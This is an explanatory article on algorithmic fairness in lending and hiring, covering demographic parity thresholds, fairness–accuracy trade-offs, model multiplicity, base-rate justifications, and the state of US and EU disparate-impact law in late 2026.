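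threshold for A = 1/2 + t / (2w_A)

threshold for B = 1/2 − t / (2w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of all applicants, and t is the smallest number that brings the gap within the limit. (A corollary in the paper prints shifts twice as large, but the theorem gives these.)

If the lender refuses someone from group A with a score of v, above 0.5, it expects to lose 2v − 1 correct decisions, which is close to zero for someone just above the threshold. It should first reverse the decisions that lose the least accuracy per unit of gap removed, and stop when the gap reaches the limit. At that point, the next reversal would lose the same accuracy per unit of gap removed in either group, and t is that loss. Zeng and colleagues derive this rule using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests that detect as much as possible while keeping false alarms under a limit.

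In the running example, the rule gives:

| Gap | Score needed in A and B | Approved in A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.351 (no limit) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 67.5% and 32.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.200 | 0.56 and 0.44 | 60.0% and 40.0% | 70.1% |
| 0.077 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 53.8% and 46.2% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 50.0% and 50.0% | 68.3% |

Reducing the gap in decisions to the size of the gap in the data removes 15 points and lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. Removing the last 7.7 points lowers accuracy by about another 0.9. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further point removed always lowers accuracy by at least as much as the point before.

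The third row is the group-blind lender from earlier. A single cut-off of 0.5 on the test amounts to requiring a score of 0.6 from group A and 0.4 from group B, so no classifier with a gap this small could be more accurate. This result depends on the example's symmetry (equal groups, base rates equally far from one half, and a test that works the same way in both), and group-blind models usually do worse.

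The threshold moves further for a smaller group. If group B made up 10% of applicants and t were 0.05, the lender would require a score of 0.53 from group A and only 0.25 from group B. It would approve people in B with a one-in-four chance of repaying and refuse some in A with a better than even chance. This narrows the gap with the least loss of total accuracy, because changing a few decisions moves a small group's selection rate a long way, and the group's own accuracy counts for little in the total.

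Zeng and colleagues show that a lender can get the same classifier without setting two thresholds by hand, either by penalizing mistakes differently in each group during training or by resampling the training data. To reach parity by resampling in the running example, the lender would have to slightly reverse the base-rate gap, so that 47% of group A and 53% of group B repay in the training data. If it only equalized the base rates at 50%, the model would learn a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone and leave a gap of 0.077, because real applicants from group A still do better on the test.

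### When the lender may not use the group

The law may forbid a lender to use group membership in its decisions, or the lender may not know applicants' groups. In the running example, parity then requires a large loss of accuracy. A lender with only the test result has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both groups, so its gap is (TPR − FPR) × 0.2. The gap reaches zero only if the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which means ignoring the test. Accuracy then falls from 69.1% to 50%. Each percentage point of gap removed lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with at most 0.13 points for a lender that may use group membership.

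More inputs help if they give away who belongs to which group. Zeng and colleagues show that the most accurate blind rule under a limit compares the blind score with a threshold that depends on the person's inputs x:

1/2 + (t/2) × [P(A given x) / w_A − P(B given x) / w_B]

The more someone resembles a member of group A, the higher the score they need.

Suppose the lender also knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. Eighty percent of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, and within each group, address is unrelated to repayment or test results. The best blind rule that approves both groups at the same rate requires a test result of at least 0.68 in the north and 0.32 in the south. Its accuracy is 68.1%, almost as high as if the lender could use group membership directly.

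But the address now serves as a proxy for the group, and it is a poor one for people who live where most residents belong to the other group. A member of group B in the north with a result of 0.6 gets no loan, while one in the south with 0.4 does, although the first is more likely to repay.

Divol and Gaucher trace this concern to 2018 simulations by Lipton and colleagues, which also suggested that blind models trained for parity are less accurate for a given gap.

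Divol and Gaucher also construct cases in which a lender using the best blind rule with parity becomes stricter and then approves someone it used to refuse. Normally, a lender that becomes stricter would refuse some people it used to approve and never the reverse. This effect doesn't happen in every dataset, but it would be hard to explain to the people affected.

### Why near-even cases matter

A lender can reduce the gap with little loss of accuracy only by changing decisions about people with a nearly even chance of the positive outcome. In the running example, a quarter of each group has a score between 0.4 and 0.6. These borderline cases are one reason equally accurate models can make quite different decisions, which researchers call model multiplicity.

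Höltgen and Oliver calculate how far it can go. Reversing the best decision about someone whose chance of repaying is λ away from one half costs 2λ correct decisions on average. To reverse as many decisions as possible for a given loss of accuracy, one starts with the smallest λ and works outwards. The earlier example with four equally common types of applicant, who repay at rates of 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%, shows how this adds up:

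| Types whose decisions change | Share of decisions | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| The 55% type | 25% | 2.5 points |
| The two 40% types as well | 75% | 12.5 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 22.5 points |

The limit rises linearly between these rows. A model that is 5 points less accurate than the best one can lose half of those points by deciding differently on the 55% type and the other half by deciding differently on a quarter of the people in the 40% types. It can therefore differ from the best model on up to 37.5% of decisions. An older bound by Black, Raghavan and Barocas, which uses only the smallest λ, gives a limit of 50%.

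When two models both fall short of the best, the limit on how much they can disagree with each other depends on the sum of their shortfalls. Two models that are each 1 point below the best can disagree with each other at most as much as a model 2 points below can disagree with the best.

A second bound links disagreement to the gap:

change in the gap ≤ share of decisions that differ / share of people in the smaller group

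If the two groups are the same size, reversing the decisions about the 55% type could therefore change the gap by up to 0.25 / 0.5, or 50 percentage points, while lowering accuracy by 2.5 points. The change would be that large if everyone of that type belonged to the same group. If the type were equally common in both groups, reversing all those decisions would change both selection rates by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. So how much multiplicity helps a decision-maker reduce the gap depends on which group the near-even cases belong to.

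Höltgen and Oliver see their results as a challenge to the idea of a strict trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but Zeng and colleagues prove that there is one. I think these results conflict less than they seem to.

Zeng and colleagues compare classifiers with the best possible one. Narrowing the gap from there loses almost no accuracy at first, because the first people whose decisions change have a nearly even chance of either outcome. Höltgen and Oliver compare trained models, which usually fall short of the best possible classifier, so a different model can have a smaller gap without being less accurate.

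### Deleting the group coefficient

For logistic regression, Höltgen and Oliver also work out a reduction that is always available. If one sets the group coefficient c_G to zero and changes nothing else, members of group B with scores between σ(c_G) and 0.5 now get a yes, and all other decisions stay the same. The gap falls by these members' share of group B, unless it reverses.

In the income data, that is the reduction of about 14.5 points described earlier. The paper's limits on the loss of accuracy are inconsistent: 9.7 points by the printed formula, but 0.7 in the text. The limit can be recomputed if the scores are calibrated. The women whose decisions change have scores of at least 0.30, so each change reduces the number of correct decisions by at most 0.4 on average. These women make up 6.9% of everyone in the data, so the loss is at most 2.8 points.

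Retraining is usually the better choice, because the other coefficients and the intercept can adjust. The running example shows the difference:

| | Approved in A and B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware model | 67.5% and 32.5% | 0.351 | 70.5% |
| Group coefficient set to zero | 67.5% and 60.4% | 0.071 | 67.8% |
| Retrained without the group | 53.8% and 46.2% | 0.077 | 69.1% |
| Separate thresholds at parity | 50.0% and 50.0% | 0 | 68.3% |

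Deleting the coefficient applies the model's lower standard for group A to everyone, so the lender approves too many people. Separate thresholds would close the gap completely and be more accurate than deleting the coefficient.

### Stripping group information from a model

Some developers try to remove the gap at an earlier stage, in a neural network's internal representation, which is the list of numbers the network computes from its inputs and uses to make its prediction. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too, so demographic parity holds at every threshold.

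Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested what is lost by doing this. They did 1,800 training runs on five tabular datasets and 60 on two tasks of detecting disease in chest X-rays. To vary the base-rate gap in the tabular data, they equalized the base rates, left them as they were, or removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of stripping. One makes the representation's distribution the same in both groups overall. The other makes it the same only among people with the same outcome, which leads to equalized odds instead of parity.

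The table shows the results after half of the positive cases were removed from one group. Each cell gives ordinary training first, then overall stripping, then stripping within outcomes.

| Data | Demographic parity gap | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
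| Communities and crime | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

Overall stripping nearly closed the demographic parity gap on every dataset, but on the tabular data it made the models much worse at ranking people. On the Dutch census, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71, and the difference between the groups' error rates grew sixfold. Stripping within outcomes reduced accuracy far less but left most of the parity gap on two datasets.

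Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should generally avoid overall stripping when base rates differ. Their tabular results support this better than their X-ray results, where stripping lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and also shrank the equalized-odds gap. That gap shrank on COMPAS too. The stripping was incomplete on the X-rays, though, since separate models could still guess the patient's sex from the stripped representations better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64.

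The side effects grew with the base-rate gap. On COMPAS, the equalized-odds gap under overall stripping was 0.11 with half of the positive cases removed and 0.20 with three-quarters removed. In ordinary models, the demographic parity gap grew instead.

Parikh and colleagues also compared the sum of the groups' error rates with the lower bound, which they credit to McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019). None of 2,040 evaluations fell below it. Since the bound is a theorem, a violation would have meant a mistake in the code. The distance above the bound is more informative. In the COMPAS data with three-quarters of the positive cases removed, the base-rate gap was 0.35 and overall stripping left a parity gap of 0.04, so the error rates had to add up to at least 0.31. They added up to 0.83. As with the lender's test, most of the error came from weak prediction rather than from the minimum error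 that reducing the parity gap requires.

Parity achieved this way can also disappear when the population changes. Models that Parikh and colleagues trained with equal base rates and overall stripping had a parity gap of 0.02. When they tested the same models on data with three-quarters of one group's positive cases removed, the gap was 0.19.

A lender that cares about only one decision doesn't need any of this. Parity at a single threshold requires only equal selection rates, and Parikh and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds after training when nothing stricter is needed.

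### Finding a fairer model without building it

These methods all require access to the model or its training data. Someone who challenges a company's model in court usually has neither, but under US employment law they may have to show that a less discriminatory model would have served the company equally well. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show this by training only small models.

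Cen and colleagues start from the frontier between performance and fairness, the curve that gives the lowest achievable loss for each size of gap. If the company's model lies well above the curve, a fairer model with the same performance exists. Finding the frontier for a large model would normally require training many large models. They derive a formula in which the model's size and the amount of training data only move the curve up or down. The curve's shape depends on the population, so an auditor can learn the shape from small models.

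The auditor needs four things: test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the company's model, and the amount of data the company trained it on. The procedure is then:

1. Train small models with different penalties on the gap, and measure each one's loss and gap on the test data.
2. Fit the formula's seven constants to the best of these models, if possible for several model sizes.
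3. Put the size and data volume of the company's model into the formula, and compare its actual performance with the resulting curve.

Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough, because the formula has seven constants. But a curve with seven adjustable constants can usually pass very close to seven points whether or not the formula is right, so with only seven models the auditor would have no check on the fit. Their own experiments used 100 penalty settings with three runs each.

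Those experiments used 10,000 synthetic people with 20 inputs each. The formula's derivation assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other inputs and that it shifts everyone's log-odds by a constant, as in a logistic regression with one group coefficient. The experiments dropped the first assumption and kept the second. The fitted curves followed the measured frontiers well for models of different sizes, though several sets of constants fitted about equally well. Cen and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, so they did not test whether the formula extrapolates to other amounts of data, and they have not yet tried the method on real data.

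They call the method conservative because the auditor may miss some good models and so underestimate how much fairer the company's model could have been. The method is conservative only if the extrapolation is sound. They also suggest that an auditor might fit a curve below all the measured points, which would make the estimate less conservative.

The choice of measures matters more when the dispute is about decisions. Cen and colleagues measure performance by the loss that training minimizes, and fairness by the gap in average scores. That gap can be quite different from the gap in approvals, as it is for the group-aware lender (0.2 against 0.35). An auditor who found a model with a smaller gap in average scores would still have to check that it also narrows the gap in approvals at the threshold the company uses.

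## Does a difference in base rates justify a gap in decisions?

A lender can often narrow its approval gap at little cost, but it may object that the gap is justified because group A repays more often than group B. This objection assumes that the records measure what the lender cares about and that an accurate forecast is a good enough reason to approve one group more often. Even if both assumptions are granted, the lender still has to decide how large a gap they justify, since decisions can enlarge the gap in the data.

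### What a base rate measures

A base rate is calculated from labels, and a label can mismeasure what it is meant to capture, as rearrest can for reoffending. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. Universities want students who will succeed, and may define success as graduating within six years. That definition counts students as failures if they take longer for social or economic reasons but do well in the end, and such students may be more common in some groups. In an example by Plecko and Bareinboim, a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, which show whom its managers chose rather than who could do the job.

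Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups leave prison, and 500 in each group commit another crime. The police catch 400 of the offenders in group A and 300 in group B. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 30%, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and sufficiency on these records. But it would miss 20% of the actual offenders in group A and 40% in group B, and no check against the recorded outcomes could reveal this.

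### Two worldviews

Since the construct usually can't be measured, people have to make assumptions about it. In 2016, Friedler and colleagues described two such assumptions, which they called "worldviews". Under "we're all equal", the construct has the same distribution in both groups, so a gap in the records does not reflect a real difference. Under "what you see is what you get", the records match the construct.

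Yeom and Tschantz connect each worldview to a fairness criterion. The criterion must never let the gap in decisions exceed the gap in the construct, and a model with perfect knowledge of the construct must always meet it. If the groups are equal, demographic parity qualifies, because a perfect model would select both groups at the same rate. If the records are right, equalized odds qualifies. Two people may therefore agree that a model should not exaggerate real differences and still demand incompatible rules, because only one of them trusts the records.

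### When half of the gap is real

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview often holds in practice, so they propose one in between. It assumes that the gap in the construct is a fraction α of the gap in the records, where α lies between 0 and 1. A model then passes their "α-disparity test" if

|s_A − s_B| ≤ α × |p_A − p_B|

If the recorded base-rate gap is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the real gap is 0.1. A model with a demographic parity gap of 0.15 then has a gap a quarter smaller than the recorded one but one and a half times the real one. An auditor who compared the model only with the records would report that it shrinks the gap, even though it amplifies the real gap, which is the one that matters.

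The test sorts the lenders from earlier sections by how much they need to trust the records. All of them face base rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Decisions | Gap | Smallest α that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware model, threshold 0.5 | 0.351 | None |
| Separate thresholds, 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Equalized odds, with rates of 80% and 20% | 0.120 | 0.6 |
| Group-blind model, threshold 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.38 |
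| Equal approval rates | 0 | 0 |

The group-aware lender fails even if every label is correct, while the group-blind lender fails only if more than about three-fifths of the recorded gap is spurious.

Overestimating and underestimating α have different consequences. Suppose again that half of a 0.2 gap is real. If a regulator assumed that none of it was real and required equal approval rates, even a lender with perfect information would have error rates averaging at least 5% across the two groups. If the regulator assumed that all of it was real, it would allow a gap of 0.2, twice the real one.

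The data don't determine the value of α. Yeom and Tschantz leave it to "social research and public dialogue", and they treat a failed test as a reason to investigate a model, not as a requirement to adjust its output. α also describes only the size of the gap, so even if it is 1, the labels can be wrong about many individuals, as long as the errors leave the gap unchanged.

A gap of the right size does not by itself justify the decisions, either. Suppose a lender ignores the test and approves a random 60% of group A and a random 40% of group B. Its gap equals the base-rate gap, so it passes with an α of 1, but its decisions are unrelated to repayment within each group. Yeom and Tschantz offer a stricter definition of amplification that rules out this case. For a yes-or-no construct, the gap in decisions may not exceed the real gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates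 for both groups combined. Here those rates are 52% and 48%, so the largest gap allowed is 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.008. By this definition, a real difference between groups justifies a gap only to the extent that the decisions respond to the construct. If the labels are right, the group-blind lender's gap of 0.077 is exactly the largest this definition allows for its decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

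Selective labels (the lack of outcomes for refused applicants) also distort base rates, because the repayment rates in a lender's records depend on its earlier decisions as well as on its applicants. The table shows what four earlier lenders would have recorded in the running example, where 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would repay.

| Earlier lender's rule | Test result needed, A and B | Recorded repayment, A and B | Recorded gap (points) |
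|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 0.61 and 0.39 | 78.3% and 58.3% | 20.0 |
| Same test result for everyone | 0.50 and 0.50 | 77.1% and 59.9% | 17.2 |
| Same probability of repayment for everyone | 0.09 and 0.91 | 72.6% and 66.2% | 6.4 |
| Much stricter with group B | 0.09 and 2.00 | 72.6% and 82.3% | −9.7 |

The applicants are the same in every row. The last lender approved only the 8% of group B with the best results, so its records show group B repaying more often than group A. A recorded gap can therefore be too small as well as too large, which an α between 0 and 1 cannot represent.

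This problem can distort scores less than it distorts base rates. If the earlier lender looked only at the group and the test result, the approved applicants with a given result are typical of everyone in their group with that result. A model can then learn correct scores for them, but its scores for results that always led to refusal are guesses. If loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions, the approved applicants may differ from refused ones who look identical in the data. The lender could check by approving a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but this would lead to more defaults.

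### Is an accurate prediction a justification?

People who defend gaps in decisions argue that a single standard of risk treats everyone alike, and that it will select more people from a group with more high-risk members. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who reject the argument, attribute a version of it to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. On that account, more Black defendants have high COMPAS scores partly because more of them have prior arrests, which predict reoffending. Equalizing the groups' results would then mean releasing some defendants who are more dangerous than others who are detained, which would make the public less safe. Yeom and Tschantz similarly argue that a model that predicts physical strength could become useless if it had to select men and women at the same rate.

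Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the supposed loss of accuracy from a fairness constraint is measured against biased labels. They argue that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes, and they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. A fairness constraint might then correct a distortion in the labels instead of making predictions worse. They think it could even improve predictions of violent crime.

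This reply weakens the evidence for a real gap, but it does not show that the groups are equal. If nobody can measure reoffending, nobody can measure how a fairness constraint affects the ability to predict it either. The defenders also face a difficulty, because many of them accept that arrest data are biased, and a score calibrated for rearrest might only predict the behaviour of the police. The accuracy argument is stronger for outcomes that take less discretion to record than an arrest does, such as a missed loan payment.

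Even with perfect labels, accuracy can justify only the part of a gap that can't be removed without making the classifier less accurate. In the New York income data, removing sex from the logistic regression reversed the gap and barely reduced accuracy.

Another objection is moral, and better measurement would not resolve it. Group B may repay less often because past discrimination left its members with lower savings. A lender that predicts this correctly makes no statistical mistake, but it passes the effects of the earlier injustice on to people who did not cause it. Others would reply that governments, not individual lenders, should repair the injustice.

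### The three steps of a US claim

US employment law has a procedure for deciding whether an employer can justify a gap. The Justice Department describes it in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion on the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. A claim that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
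2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

Suppose an employer uses the test from the running example, and 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would do the job well. The employer hires everyone with a result of at least 2, which is 10.4% of group A and 7.7% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold. In both groups, about 16% of the capable applicants and 2% of the others pass, so the whole difference comes from the base rates.

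The worker could still establish a disparate impact, because the usual comparison of selection rates doesn't account for base rates. Base rates matter at the second step, where the employer can show that the test predicts performance. Of the people it hires, 91% in group A and 82% in group B do the job well. At the third step, the worker might propose a pass mark of 1, which would raise the ratio to 0.81. But then only 83% of those who pass in group A and 68% in group B would do well, so the employer could argue that the lower mark is less effective. The worker would do better to propose a different test or model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap, and such models often exist.

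The employer's defence depends on how accurate its measure of performance is. If the employer relies on ratings from supervisors who undervalue group B's work, those ratings could create the base-rate gap that appears to justify the test.

A difference in base rates is also not a defence by itself. The employer has to show that its practice identifies suitable people. Rejecting applicants because their group does worse on average would be intentional discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the company required a high school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test. Black applicants met these requirements less often, but the company lost because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance.

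The choice of comparison matters too. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were not white, while most people in other jobs at the company were. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough and that workers must identify the specific practice responsible for the disparity. In 1991, Congress overrode the decision's rule on who must prove business necessity but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

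### May a threshold enlarge a justified gap?

The second step leaves open whether business necessity covers only the gap in the data or also the extra gap that a threshold creates. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two standards. Under weak business necessity, a decision-maker may pass on a difference in the data, but the threshold may not change it. Under strong business necessity, the threshold may change it by any amount. In their hiring example, where 51% of men and 49% of women were hired in the past, the weak standard permits a gap of two percentage points and the strong one a gap of 100.

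They apply the standards separately to each causal route from group to decision. A route that has no business justification may contribute nothing at all. An extended version of the hiring example shows how this works. The coefficients below are invented, but they satisfy the paper's conditions. (Plecko and Bareinboim describe the education variable as having a PhD or not, but their formulas treat it as continuous.)

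probability of being hired = 0.1 + 0.1 (for men) + 0.5 × education

Education is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.1 to 1.1 among men. In the past, the company hired 35% of the women and 50% of the men. With a threshold of 0.5, it would hire 20% of the women and 50% of the men.

| Route | Gap in past hiring | Added by the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender directly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
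| Through education | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If a court accepted education as a business necessity but not gender, the company could have a gap of 0.05 under the weak standard and 0.10 under the strong one. It would have to remove the direct effect of gender under either standard.

The weak standard is hard to meet with an ordinary threshold. If we ignore the separate routes, it would let the group-aware lender in the running example keep 0.20 of its 0.35 gap. The lender could reach 0.20 with thresholds of 0.56 for group A and 0.44 for group B, but that would openly apply different standards to the two groups. It could instead use a lottery based on the scores, but it would then make many more mistakes. Taken literally, the weak standard also prohibits a threshold that narrows the gap, which seems odd for an anti-discrimination rule.

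Both standards treat the recorded outcomes as correct. In the hiring example, those outcomes are managers' past decisions, so passing on the gap in the data may repeat the managers' discrimination. A court that adopted either standard would still have to ask whether the label measures ability. Neither standard is part of US law, which has no settled rule about thresholds.

### US law in December 2026

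The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to eliminate this form of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. (The FTC is a consumer-protection agency that also polices some lenders.)

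In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims in lending. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to a PolicyRisk summary (2026). The FTC's two commissioners then voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported on 7 August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The agency will still pursue lenders that discriminate intentionally. Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). The Fair Housing Act covers home loans but not, for example, car loans.

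The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October to overturn the CFPB's rule, and the case is pending. Rouzer (2026) explains their arguments in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. One of their objections is that the rule prohibits some credit programmes designed to reduce racial disparities.

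In employment, the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to use the Guidelines. The proposal had gone to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

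The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June would also make claims much harder to win. It argues that employers need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. Under this standard, almost any model with some predictive value would pass the second step, however much its threshold widened the gap. Most disputes would then be about causation and whether an equally effective alternative exists.

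The opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts. Workers can still bring private claims unless judges rule otherwise, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* explains. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states reaffirmed in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that their states would keep enforcing their own laws, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. An employer or lender that ignores a gap in its decisions therefore faces less risk from federal agencies, but individuals and states can still sue it.

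### What the two sides argue

The federal agencies mainly object that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses to make decisions based on race. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

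The FTC adds that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so officials can choose whom to pursue. It quotes Justice Thomas's criticism that supporters of disparate-impact claims assume the institution caused a gap that may reflect "disparities that exist outside of it". It also criticizes the statistics because investigators often estimate race from surnames and addresses when records don't include it, so the size of the gap may be uncertain. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the FTC trusts judges to recognize it even when it is hidden behind a neutral excuse.

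The state attorneys general answer that intent is often hidden or absent, and that examining effects can expose disguised discrimination and unconscious prejudice and remove barriers that serve no purpose. They emphasize that the law prohibits only unjustified effects, and that whether an effect is justified depends on the context. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's new priorities because employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases. The plaintiffs in the lending case say that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. This comparison partly answers the argument from base rates, but applicants may still differ in ways that these variables miss.

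The arithmetic of base rates supports part of each side's argument. The agencies are right that an unbiased practice will usually produce a gap when base rates differ, so a gap alone is weak evidence of discrimination. But under the three-step procedure, a gap alone was never sufficient. Disparities outside an institution also don't always explain the whole gap in its decisions. In the running example, they explain a gap of 0.20, but the group-aware lender's gap is 0.35. The lender's choice of model and threshold adds the other 0.15, with no intent to discriminate. A law against only intentional discrimination would have difficulty addressing that 0.15 unless it objected to the use of group membership as an input.

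The opinion also creates a problem for employers who want to choose a model with a smaller gap. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But under the third step of a disparate-impact claim, an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective practice with less impact. If two models are equally accurate, an employer who picks the one with the smaller gap might comply with one part of the law and, on the Office's reading, break another. Courts have not resolved this conflict.

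### Indirect discrimination in the EU

European Union law calls the equivalent idea indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive has no four-fifths rule, and its "necessary" is a stricter standard than the Office of Legal Counsel's "helpful". A real difference in base rates can help justify a practice, but it does not entitle a business to decide by group membership itself. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate actuarial data.
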